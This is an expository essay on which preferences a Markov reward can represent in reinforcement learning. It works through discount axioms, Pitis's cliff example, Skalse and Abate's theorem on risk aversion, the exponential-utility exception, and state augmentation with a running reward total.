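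Memorylessness permits some odd rankings that additivity forbids. Suppose a delivery run has two halves, and the designer prefers a clean first half to a scratched one and a fast second half to a slow one. If her preferences are memoryless, she could still rank "clean, then fast" below "scratched, then slow", because a clean first half might multiply the value of the second half by a number close to zero. If her preferences also satisfy additivity, a run that is better in both halves is always better overall.

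A constant discount violates additivity, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a designer can imitate it by changing the environment. A discount of 0.9 on plain rewards has the same effect as a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. This suits a designer who discounts because the robot might break down. If she is just impatient, the model then includes a risk she doesn't believe in.

They also define an even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, for goals where only the final state matters. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. The utility of a run from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, where $\phi$ assigns a potential to each state. Any loop has utility 0, including pacing from A to B and back. But a robot that reaches the charger late gets the same utility as one that reaches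 it early, so even the preferences of our original designer, who only wants the robot charged soon, violate this axiom.

| Axiom added to the usual four | Utility | Numbers needed for the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any $u(h)$ | One per history |
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)u(h)$, with $m(t) > 0$ | 18 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, with $0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$ | 18 |
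| Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ | 9 |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ | 3 |

### Pitis's cliff

Letting the discount vary is more than a technical convenience. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which a fixed discount badly misrepresents a simple set of preferences.

An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, which has three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis values walking the low path forever at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if the agent does it right away and 70 if it takes one more step on the middle path first. Jumping twice in a row from the high path to reach the low one is worth 70 if the agent starts right away and 60 if it takes one more step on the high path first.

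These preferences don't look irrational, yet with one state for each path, no reward and fixed discount below 1 can fit all seven numbers. One extra step lowers the value by 10 on both the middle path (from 80 to 70) and the high path (from 70 to 60). With a fixed discount $\gamma$, each further step lowers the value by $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so lingering forever lowers it by $10/(1-\gamma)$ in total on either path. Lingering forever is then worth $80 - 10/(1-\gamma)$ on the middle path and $70 - 10/(1-\gamma)$ on the high one. At a discount of 0.9, for example, these values are −20 and −30. Whatever the discount, the middle path comes out 10 better than the high path, when it should be 50 worse.

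Separate discounts remove the problem. Pitis gives one set of rewards and discounts that fits all the values, shown here next to the rewards one would need at a fixed discount of 0.9:

| Step | Pitis's reward | Pitis's discount | Reward at a fixed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
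| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

The penalty for lingering on the high path now halves at every step (10, 5, 2.5 and so on) and totals 20, which reduces 70 to 50. On the middle path, the penalty shrinks by only an eighth at each step and totals 80, which reduces 80 to 0.

The example is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis, because all of Pitis's discounts lie between 0 and 1 and the theorem allows them to vary. But it does count against the usual practice of picking one discount for a whole task.

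### Discounts above 1

Pitis derives his discounts from seven axioms. The preferences are over prospects, his term for a starting state together with a policy. He avoids finished histories because they leave out what might have happened. If a walker narrowly avoided a dangerous stretch of cliff, for example, its history doesn't show what it would have done there.

Four of the axioms are versions of the usual ones. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behavior from the starting state. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after taking that action. Horizon continuity requires that, as $n$ grows, following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another become as good as never switching. Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or the earlier history.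 This assumption serves much the same purpose as memorylessness, and the result is the same recursion, with a reward and a positive multiplier for each state and action. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, he derives the recursion from expected utility and dynamic consistency alone, for plans that don't randomize.

Nothing in these axioms keeps a multiplier below 1 at every step. Pitis changes the cliff so that a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle. He then sets the discount for staying high at 1.2. If the walker always tries to stay and, after a trip, jumps to the low path, its value $U$ satisfies

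$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$$

which gives 182.5. The value is finite because the walker gets another try only half the time, so the future on the high path effectively shrinks by 0.6 at each step. The sum along the single history in which it never trips is infinite, but that history has a probability of zero.

Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had earlier reached the same recursion and ruled out discounts above 1. They assumed that every conceivable history has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. A discount above 1 would break that bound, because repeating the same step enough times before a valuable future would make the utility arbitrarily large. Pitis replies that many conceivable histories can't happen, and that a chess player need not have a preference about playing the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues include the limit of 1 in their definition of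 the discount.

The punctual designer assigns values of 9, 8.5 and 7 to arriving after no wait, one wait and two. No discount between 0 and 1 fits these values, but a multiplier of 3 does. Suppose each wait has a reward of −18.5 and triples the utility of whatever follows. Then one wait gives −18.5 + 3 × 9 = 8.5, and two give −18.5 + 3 × 8.5 = 7. So her preference over arrival times is compatible with memorylessness after all. But Pitis's axioms rule out this solution, because the robot can wait in A forever and the value of doing so would fall without limit. The solution also has a strange side effect, since each wait would triple the importance of everything else the robot does later.

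Most deep reinforcement learning methods use the same discount in every state, typically 0.99 or 0.995, as Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdaGamma*. Their method learns a discount for each state, between 0.900 and 0.999. Adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, raised the average score on a simulated walking task from about 5,371 to 6,908. This gain isn't evidence about anyone's preferences, because both versions are scored by the same reward total and the varying discount only helps the algorithm learn. Their convergence proof also requires every discount to stay below a bound less than 1, so it doesn't cover Pitis's discount of 1.2.

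### The optimizing MDP

Pitis also proves something in favor of fixed discounts. For any preference that satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward gives the optimal policy its true value in every state and also gives the right value to any single departure from it. He calls the result the optimizing MDP. If $U^*$ is the utility of behaving optimally, the reward is

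$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

The last column of the cliff table shows this reward for a discount of 0.9. An agent with this reward correctly learns to jump down to the low path as soon as it can, and correctly values doing so at 80 from the middle and 70 from the top.

This reward causes a problem if the agent never finds the way down, because it ranks walking the middle path forever above walking the high path forever, which is worth 50 more to the designer. Pitis shows that, with finitely many states, an agent's true shortfall is a linear function of its shortfall in the optimizing MDP. This gives some reason to hope that an agent that does better by the substitute reward also tends to do better by the true one, but he stresses that reversals like the one on the cliff can still happen. He also suspects that people's goals may be too complex for any agent to pursue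 optimally, in which case what matters is how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

The designer must already know the value of behaving optimally to write this reward, so using it is hardly more practical than rewarding the robot for following a known policy. The result matters more for inverse reinforcement learning. Since an optimizing MDP exists for every fixed discount, an observer can't tell from an agent's optimal behavior which discount it has, or whether its discount is fixed.

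### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far the reward has depended on the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for a designer who watches the run herself and has preferences over histories of her own observations. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward and a discount for each of her observations, including those of scratches that the robot can't sense.

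She could then send the robot the reward and the discount as two signals. Bowling and colleagues prefer a single number with the discounts already multiplied in, because a standard agent receives only a reward. But with a discount of 0.9, the reward for the step from B to the charger is 9 for a robot that went straight there and 8.1 for one that waited once. A robot that doesn't keep track of time can't distinguish these cases, so it gets different rewards for what looks like the same step.

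The fifth axiom is much easier to satisfy in this version because the designer's observations can include a record of the past. If they include a count of the waits, the punctual designer has a Markov reward and needs no unusual multiplier. Bowling and colleagues suggest that any reward a finite-state machine can compute should become Markov in this way. Whether a goal satisfies the axiom therefore depends partly on what the designer records at each step, and any claim that a goal has no Markov reward is relative to a particular list of observations. The theorem still rules out some goals, because the record must be small enough for someone to keep.

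### A second holiday

Without such a record, the axiom rules out many everyday preferences. Suppose a person values a holiday at 10 and a pay rise at 7. A second holiday soon after the first adds only 4, because the novelty has worn off.

This alone doesn't violate the axiom. Two holidays are worth 14, and 14 = 10 + 0.4 × 10, so a holiday could simply have a discount of 0.4. But that discount would apply to everything after the holiday, including the pay rise, which would then add only 2.8. For most people, a holiday doesn't make a pay rise less valuable. If the rise still adds 7, a holiday followed by a rise is worth 17, which requires a discount of 1, so no single discount fits both cases. The axiom lets a holiday reduce the value of everything later in proportion, but not the value of holidays in particular.

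The failure of memorylessness is easier to see. At the start, the person prefers a holiday to a pay rise, but after one holiday they prefer the pay rise, so adding the same past to both options has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of conflict in a task that requires an agent to take opposite actions in two states.

The remedy is again to record the past, and Pitis gives a general method. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same state and lead the agent to rank all future policies identically, and each group of such histories becomes a new state. In the holiday example, "has been away" and "has not been away" may be enough. If the novelty slowly returns, the state also needs the date of the last trip. Pitis warns that the number of groups can be uncountable even when the original states are few. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov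 Decision Processes* (2026) builds a record of the past into the axioms. An agent compares plans paired with a summary of what has happened, and each step updates the summary.

A planning program that has no record of earlier years, and whose state is the same each year, has to treat each year alike. Given a Markov reward of 10 for a holiday and 7 for a pay rise, it would book the holiday both times. Two holidays would be worth 14 to the person, while one of each would be worth 17.

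## Why maximizing expected total reward is neutral toward risk in reward

An agent that maximizes its expected total reward is risk-neutral in reward, meaning that it is indifferent between a certain return and any gamble with the same expected return. For people, the value of a gamble can depend on the past, since those with little to fall back on often refuse risks that they would take if they had plenty. The value of a holiday can also depend on whether the person has already had one. A Markov reward can't express either dependence.

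For any particular reward function, risk neutrality follows from the definition of expected return. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected return prefers the gamble because its expected return is 5.5. The agent would also prefer an even chance of gaining 1,000,011 or losing 1,000,000 to the reliable 5, because that gamble averages 5.5 too.

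This risk neutrality doesn't yet count against the reward hypothesis, which claims only that some reward fits the designer's preferences. If she prefers the reliable policy, she may just have chosen the wrong reward. Her preference is a counterexample only if no other Markov reward would make the agent as cautious about the original total as she is. Usually none would, but the definition of expected return isn't enough to show this.

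### Caution in a single choice

In a task with only one step, the designer can always find such a reward. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with money. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays $1,000,000 on average. One reason is that $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. For example, if the utility of an amount is its square root, the $900,000 has a utility of 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of 707.

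The square root is a concave function, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Applying an increasing concave function to a person's utility doesn't change how they rank sure outcomes, but it makes them more cautious about gambles. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms permit this because under them each outcome is a separate item that can have any utility. If the choice between 5 and the gamble on 11 is the whole task, the designer can replace each reward with its square root. The reliable policy then earns 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

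When a task has several steps, the outcomes are whole histories, and the return of a history must be the sum of its steps' rewards. Given an original reward with return $G_1$, the designer wants a second Markov reward whose return $G_2$ equals $f(G_1)$ for some concave $f$. Taking the square root of every reward doesn't achieve this. Two steps that earn 8 each total 16, whose square root is 4, but the square roots of the rewards add up to about 5.66.

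### The same gamble with and without an earlier gain

Suppose a fair coin pays the agent 0 or 10. Either way, the agent arrives in the same state, where it can take a sure 4 or flip another fair coin for 10 or 0. There is no discount, and the designer's utility is the square root of the total. Her expected utility depends on the first payment as follows:

| First payment | Take the 4 | Flip the coin |
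|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | (√10 + √0) / 2 = 1.58 |
| 10 | √14 = 3.74 | (√20 + √10) / 2 = 3.82 |

She wants the agent to take the 4 if it has nothing and to flip the coin if it already has 10. The square root curves sharply between 0 and 10 but is nearly straight between 10 and 20, so the flip's larger average matters more to her once the agent has 10. Under her utility, the flip is as good as a sure 2.50 when the agent has nothing, which is less than the 4 on offer, and as good as a sure 4.57 when it has 10, which is more.

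The policy she wants has an expected utility of 2.91, the average of 2 and 3.82. Always taking the 4 gives 2.87, and always flipping gives 2.70. Choosing at random, with the same odds whatever the first payment was, gives between 2.70 and 2.87.

No Markov reward on these states makes her policy uniquely optimal. The state at the moment of choice doesn't record the first payment, so under any Markov reward, each option, taking the 4 or flipping, has the same expected value after either payment. If one option has the higher value, always choosing it is at least as good as her policy. If the two values are equal, every policy ties. Her policy can be one of several optimal policies, as it is under a reward of 0 everywhere, but it can't be the only one. A discount that depends on the first payment doesn't help, because it changes only how much the second stage counts after each payment.

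Penalizing every departure from the desired policy worked for the pacing robot, but it doesn't work here. The designer's policy isn't stationary, because it takes different actions in the same state.

Bowling and colleagues point out that a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. So no Markov reward has the same optimum as a goal whose optimal policies all have to remember the past. In their example, the agent randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, it should choose the payment that brings the total to 1. They attribute the failure to a violation of the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The square-root example isolates that axiom better, because a variance penalty can also violate independence. The designer's square root is an ordinary utility over histories, so her preferences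 satisfy the first four axioms. They violate memorylessness, because an earlier payment of 10 reverses her choice between the same two futures.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

The square root might just be an unlucky choice of utility. Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that rules out every other concave function as well, provided the discount is fixed. Let $\gamma$ be a fixed discount of at least 0.5 but below 1, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns of two Markov rewards under that discount. Suppose the two returns put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, ties included. According to the theorem, one return is then just a rescaling of the other:

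$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

with the same two numbers $a$ and $b$ for every sequence.

Rescaling a return in this way, like rescaling a utility, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. So if two Markov rewards give the same ranking of all histories that occur with certainty, they also give the same ranking of all lotteries over histories. In a single choice, by contrast, we can't infer anything about how much risk someone will accept from how they rank outcomes that are certain.

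An example with a discount of 0.5 shows how the ranking of histories that are certain to occur determines the ranking of gambles. Suppose there are three kinds of step, which earn 0, 4 and 10. Earning 4 forever has a return of 8. Repeating the pattern 0, 10, 10, 0 forever also has a return of 8, because the first four steps contribute 0 + 5 + 2.5 + 0 = 7.5 and each later block of four contributes a sixteenth as much as the block before it.

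A second reward that ranks guaranteed histories the same way must also give these two histories equal returns. Suppose it assigns 0 to the worst kind of step and 1 to the best. The repeating pattern then has a return of 0.8, so the middle step must get 0.4 for an endless run of it to have the same return. A coin flip between the best and worst steps has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent still prefers it to a guaranteed middle step. The designer can't reverse this preference without changing how the reward ranks guaranteed histories.

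The same argument works for any number of steps and any discount from 0.5 up to 1. For each kind of step, some mixture of the best and worst steps over time has the same return as repeating that step forever. Any second reward must preserve this equality, so it must place the step at the same fraction of the distance between worst and best. Each step's new reward is therefore the same affine function of its old reward, and the new return is an affine function of the old return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured a middling outcome by finding an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. Here a history that mixes the best and worst steps without any chance replaces the gamble, so the designer cannot choose an attitude to risk.

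In their own geometric proof, Skalse and Abate represent each history by a list of the discounted number of times each state-action pair occurs. The return is a linear function of this list. They show that histories made of only two kinds of step fill the whole line between "always the first" and "always the second", and that this determines the linear function up to scale and a constant.

This step uses the assumption that the discount is at least 0.5. The time steps of a history have weights 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, and for every amount between 0 and the total, some selection of these weights must add up to it. At 0.5, this works like writing a fraction in binary. At 0.4, the weights after the first add up to only about 0.67, and the first is already 1, so no selection adds up to 0.8.

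The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utilities, which Skalse and Abate cover in four corollaries. If a reward with return $G$ is nontrivial and the discount is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward has a return equal to a power of $G$ (such as its square root), its logarithm, a quadratic $G - \alpha G^2$ or an exponential. The paper prints the exponential utility as $1 - e^{\alpha c}$ with a positive $\alpha$, which would make larger returns worse, instead of the usual $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$. This error doesn't affect the result because the corollary covers every nonzero $\alpha$, including negative ones.

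These results also affect programs that learn a reward from people. Most such programs fit a Markov reward to their data, and Skalse and Abate warn that this model is wrong for many goals. Suppose people compare only guaranteed histories, not gambles, and a program finds a Markov reward that matches all their answers. That reward implies a preference between any two gambles, although nobody has answered a question about risk.

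### Limits of the theorem

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a discount of at least 0.5, but it does need some lower bound. Suppose the discount is 0.1, and one reward pays 0, 0.5 or 1 for three kinds of step while another pays 0, 0.6 or 1. Under either reward, the first step at which two histories differ decides which is better, because all later steps can offset a difference of at most 0.11. The two rewards therefore rank histories the same way when outcomes are certain. Yet the first makes the agent indifferent between the middle step and a coin flip over the best and the worst, while the second makes it prefer the middle step. Similar examples exist for any discount below one third, but they have little practical importance because engineers rarely use discounts that low.

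A more serious limit is that the theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. If the two rewards have to agree only on possible histories, their returns need not have an affine relation. In Skalse and Abate's example, the environment is a tree, so only one path leads to each state. The final state then identifies the whole history, and the designer can apply any transformation to the return.

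If the payments of 0 and 10 led to two different states, each with its own endings, the states would form a tree. The designer could then give no reward at the first stage and a reward equal to the square root of the total payment at the end. Taking the 4 would earn a reward of 2 after the payment of 0 and 3.74 after the payment of 10, so the agent would choose as the designer wants.

Skalse and Abate consider this case less relevant because the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not produce the same behavior in another environment. Their objection is strong for a robot that must work in buildings the designer has never seen, but weaker for a board game whose rules she knows completely.

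Some environments that aren't trees also fall outside the theorem. In the original example, where both payments lead to the same state, suppose the designer subtracts 2 from each of the second coin's payoffs. The flip then pays 8 or −2, an average of 3, so the agent takes the sure 4. The six possible histories have returns of −2, 4, 8, 8, 14 and 18, in the same order as their original totals of 0, 4, 10, 10, 14 and 20. So a Markov reward can add some caution here without changing the ranking of possible histories. But the agent takes the 4 even when it already has 10, and so scores 2.87 by the designer's standard instead of 2.91.

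The penalty also causes problems when the second choice is repeated. If the agent faced it twice, one win and one loss would have a return of 6, while two sure payments of 4 would have a return of 8. Under the original reward, the win and the loss were better, with a total of 10 against 8. Penalties for gambling can therefore produce cautious behavior, but as the task grows they also tend to change the ranking of some histories in ways the designer did not want.

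### The exponential exception

Skalse and Abate hold the discount fixed, while Bowling and colleagues let it vary with the transition. A varying discount allows one form of risk aversion about total reward.

Suppose the designer wants to maximize the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the undiscounted total and $U$ is continuous. For this goal to have a Markov reward, $U$ must fit the multiplier form, in which each step adds a constant to the utility of what follows and multiplies that utility by a positive number. If the first step earns $x$ and the later steps earn $y$, this means

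$$U(x + y) = a(x) + b(x)\,U(y)$$

A short derivation finds all the utilities that satisfy this equation when rewards can be any real number. Set $U(0) = 0$, which the freedom of scale allows. Putting $y = 0$ into the equation gives $a(x) = U(x)$. The total doesn't depend on the order of the two amounts, so swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the same utility:

$$U(x) + b(x)\,U(y) = U(y) + b(y)\,U(x)$$

Wherever $U$ isn't zero, we can rearrange this as

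$$\frac{b(x) - 1}{U(x)} = \frac{b(y) - 1}{U(y)}$$

The left side depends only on $x$ and the right side only on $y$, so both must equal a constant $k$. Hence $b(x) = 1 + k\,U(x)$.

If $k = 0$, the equation becomes $U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y)$. Its continuous solutions are the straight lines $U(x) = cx$, which are risk-neutral. If $k$ isn't zero, substituting for $U$ gives $b(x + y) = b(x)\,b(y)$. Its continuous solutions are $b(x) = e^{cx}$, which make $U(x) = (e^{cx} - 1)/k$. So apart from constants, $U$ must be a straight line or an exponential. The risk-averse solutions are, up to scale, $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$ with $\alpha > 0$, and a larger $\alpha$ means more risk aversion.

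The reward and multiplier for this utility come from separating the first step from the rest:

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r + y)} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha y}\right)$$

A step that originally earned $r$ now earns $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$, and it multiplies everything later by $e^{-\alpha r}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the three amounts in the coin example become:

| Original reward | New reward | Multiplier |
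|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.368 |

At the second stage, the sure 4 is worth 0.330 and the coin flip is worth 0.632 / 2 = 0.316, so the agent takes the 4. If it has already earned 10, both values are multiplied by 0.368 and then increased by 0.632, so the 4 stays ahead. To this agent, the flip is worth the same as a sure 3.80, however much it has already earned. An agent with $\alpha$ below about 0.082 would flip the coin in both cases. No value of $\alpha$ makes the agent choose differently after earning 0 than after earning 10, as the square root required.

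We can picture the new reward by treating the original reward as tickets in a series of prize draws. Earning $r$ gives the agent a chance of $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$ of winning a prize and a chance of $e^{-\alpha r}$ of having to keep trying. The new expected return is the probability of winning at least once. Since a second prize adds nothing, the agent prefers a guaranteed number of tickets to an even chance of twice as many or none.

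The agent is risk-averse only about the original total. It is still risk-neutral in the new reward and its discounted return, so the exception doesn't change the fact that every agent of this kind is neutral toward the return it maximizes.

### Published results on the exponential

The algebra above derives this result directly from the multiplier form, but published work reaches the same conclusion in other ways. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces the exponential criterion in MDPs to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) derives it from the assumption that adding a fixed amount to every return raises the value of a gamble by exactly that amount. This property is why the coin flip was worth 3.80 both before and after the payment of 10. The paper also notes that an agent with this property makes the same decision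 whatever return it has accumulated.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives an algorithm can optimize exactly by working backwards from the last step. For tasks of fixed length without a discount, they conclude that an expected utility of the total reward can satisfy a Bellman equation, the recursion behind dynamic programming, only if the utility function is linear or exponential. The result also covers distributional reinforcement learning, where an algorithm tracks the whole probability distribution of the total reward. Knowing the distribution lets the algorithm estimate other measures of risk for a given policy, but it doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that this method can optimize exactly.

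If the original rewards are never negative, the multiplier in the exponential form, $e^{-\alpha r}$, lies between 0 and 1 and is a valid discount for Bowling and colleagues. A negative reward gives a multiplier above 1, which they exclude but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow. So in a task where every reward is negative, such as one where a robot loses 1 for every move, risk aversion about the total requires multipliers above 1. If all runs have the same number of steps, the designer can avoid this by adding a constant to every reward that makes them all non-negative. This shifts every total by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choices of an agent with an exponential utility.

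The exponential also causes numerical problems. With $\alpha = 1$ and a total of 200, $e^{-\alpha G}$ is about $10^{-87}$, too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trained a network to predict this exponential in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the risk-averse settings, the predictions and the learning signal were almost zero, and learning was unstable. When they trained the network on the logarithm instead and limited the size of its updates, it learned optimal policies at all four levels of risk preference they tried, whereas the original method had succeeded at only one. So the exception is usable in practice, though a program that applies the formula directly may fail to learn.

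### Why a fixed discount removes the exception

The exponential exception is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem. They compare two rewards that share one fixed discount below 1, whereas the exception starts from an undiscounted total and needs a discount that changes with the reward.

If the original return already has a fixed discount below 1, the exponential no longer fits the multiplier form. The later steps then contribute $\gamma y$ to the total instead of $y$, so the equation becomes

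$$U(x + \gamma y) = a(x) + b(x)\,U(y)$$

For a smooth, strictly increasing $U$, differentiating with respect to $y$ gives $\gamma\,U'(x + \gamma y) = b(x)\,U'(y)$. Comparing this with the case $x = 0$ shows that adding $x$ to the argument of $U'$ multiplies $U'$ by a factor that depends only on $x$. So $U'$ must be an exponential, $U'(z) = Ce^{\lambda z}$. The case $x = 0$ also requires $e^{\lambda\gamma y}$ to be proportional to $e^{\lambda y}$ for every $y$, so $\lambda = 0$. Then $U'$ is constant and $U$ is a straight line. So even a new discount that varies from step to step can't express risk aversion about a return that already has a fixed discount.

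A fixed discount makes the agent less cautious about later gambles because it shrinks the amounts at stake. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a discount of 0.9, the agent treats a gamble on the first step as an undiscounted agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ would, a gamble on the second step as if $\alpha$ were 0.09, and one on the third as if $\alpha$ were 0.081. An undiscounted agent prefers the sure 4 to the coin flip only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.082, so the discounted agent takes the 4 on the first two steps and plans to flip from the third step onward.

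If the agent recalculated on the third step and treated it as the first, it would abandon this plan and take the 4. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) that directly optimizing the exponential of a discounted return can cause this kind of inconsistency over time. They add that the optimal policy may not be stationary, which makes it harder to compute or learn.

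### Caution about each step and caution about the total

An agent that is risk-neutral in reward can still be careful about harm. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, an agent that maximizes expected reward will refuse a 1% chance of a collision unless it gains more than 10 by accepting the risk. The designer can make the agent more careful by raising the penalty. Neutrality means only that the agent treats a 1% chance of any penalty as equal to a certain loss of a hundredth of that penalty.

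An agent can also be risk-averse about money, food or battery charge while being risk-neutral in reward. Suppose the reward at each step is the square root of the dollars received on that step. A sure $4 then gives a reward of 2, and a coin flip for $10 or nothing gives an average reward of 1.58, so the agent takes the $4. It is indifferent between a sure $4 and an even chance of $16 or nothing, because both have an expected reward of 2. This is an ordinary Markov reward, and it makes the agent cautious about the amount it receives on each step.

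But this caution applies to each step separately. Suppose there are two plans for paying the agent over two steps. In the first, a single coin flip decides whether the agent receives $10 on both steps or nothing on either. In the second, the coin flip decides which step brings $10, and the other step brings nothing. Both plans give an even chance of $10 on each step, so both have an expected return of √10, or about 3.16. The agent is indifferent between them, although the second guarantees a total of $10 and the first risks ending with nothing.

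A designer whose utility is the square root of the total would prefer the guaranteed $10, which has a utility of 3.16, to an even chance of $20 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 2.24. For the agent to share her preference, she would have to make the second step's reward depend on whether the first step had paid.

Taking the square root at each step also changes how the agent ranks histories when no chance is involved. Receiving $5 on both steps has a return of 4.47, while receiving $10 on one step and nothing on the other has a return of 3.16. This ranking makes sense if the dollars pay for meals that the agent has to eat the same day. If the agent can save the money and the designer cares only about the final balance, the reward makes the agent give up money to get even payments. For example, it prefers $4 on each step, with a return of 4, to a single payment of $15, with a return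 of 3.87.

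## How an agent can still be made risk-averse about total reward

A designer who cares only about the final balance can keep the agent from giving up money for the sake of even payments. She can let the agent see how much it has earned so far and reward each step by how much it adds to the utility of the total. This works for any utility of the total, because preferences of this kind satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and can violate only the axiom about time. Other popular measures of risk, such as a penalty on variance, violate independence. A reward can still produce an optimal policy for those measures, but it can't reproduce the designer's full ranking.

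### Adding the running total to the state

State augmentation is the remedy from the holiday example, adding a record of the past to the state. Here the record is the running total of the original rewards. If a step takes the total from $c$ to $c + r$, the new reward is

$$U(c + r) - U(c)$$

These differences add up to the change in utility over the run, as with the reward that depended on the whole past. An agent that maximizes their expected sum therefore maximizes the expected utility of the total original reward.

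We can try this on the gamble in which a coin pays 0 or 10 and the agent then takes a sure 4 or flips a second coin for 10 or 0. The designer's utility is the square root of the total. The first payment brings a new reward of 0 or 3.16, and the second stage has these rewards:

| Total so far | Action | New total | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | Flip the coin | 0 or 10 | 0 or 3.16 (average 1.58) |
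| 10 | Take the 4 | 14 | 0.58 |
| 10 | Flip the coin | 10 or 20 | 0 or 1.31 (average 0.65) |

The agent now takes the 4 when it has nothing and flips when it has 10, as the designer wants. Its expected return is 2.91, which equals her expected utility.

This reward depends only on the designer's utility and the original reward, so she can use the same formula in any building. She doesn't need to know the environment in detail, as she would with the reward for a tree-shaped environment.

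Adding the running total of reward to the state makes the state larger. Suppose a task has 50 states and gives a reward of 0, 4 or 10 at each of 100 steps. By the end, the total can have 495 different values, so the agent may face 24,750 combinations of state and total. The number is this low only because every reward is a multiple of 2. With a discount of 0.9, even rewards of 0 or 1 can produce more than a million different totals in 20 steps. A practical program has to round the total or generalize across nearby values.

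An agent that can't observe its state directly has even more to track, because it needs a probability for every combination of state and total reward. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) compares a general method by Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder with a specialized one for utilities that are sums of exponentials. With 10 hidden states and totals rounded to 100 values, the general method tracks 1,000 numbers, while the specialized method tracks 20 for a sum of two exponentials.

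Discounting adds another complication, because the agent needs to compare what it has earned with rewards that are shrinking. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* solves this with a quantity called stock, which the agent updates by

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

If the discount is 0.9 and an agent that starts with no stock earns 9 on the first step, its stock becomes 10, because 9 on the first step is worth as much as 10 on the second. Stock therefore measures past earnings in the same units as future rewards.

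An agent with a square-root utility needs only the state and the stock, because multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking of gambles. Such scaling does change the ranking under an exponential utility, so an agent with that utility also needs the time.

The paper credits stock to Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who introduced it in 2011 for conditional value at risk, a different measure of risk. It also notes that David Kreps had outlined a similar quantity for undiscounted tasks in 1977. Bäuerle and Rieder studied expected utilities of the total in 2014. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a survey Bäuerle later co-wrote, extends the state in the same way for a broader family of risk measures.

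### Penalizing variance

Many researchers express caution by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average total. Suppose the designer's score is the mean minus 0.3 times the variance. She prefers a sure 1 to a coin flip for 0 or 4, but her preference reverses if each option is mixed equally with a sure 4:

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
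| Coin flip for 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Equal mixture of a sure 1 and a sure 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.825 |
| Equal mixture of the coin flip and a sure 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |

This reversal violates the independence axiom. It happens because the variance of a mixture depends on how far apart its parts are. Mixing in the sure 4 creates variance where the sure 1 had none, but it reduces the variance of the coin flip.

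Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't reproduce these preferences. The expected return of a mixture is the average of the expected returns of its parts, so whichever option is better alone is also better in the mixture.

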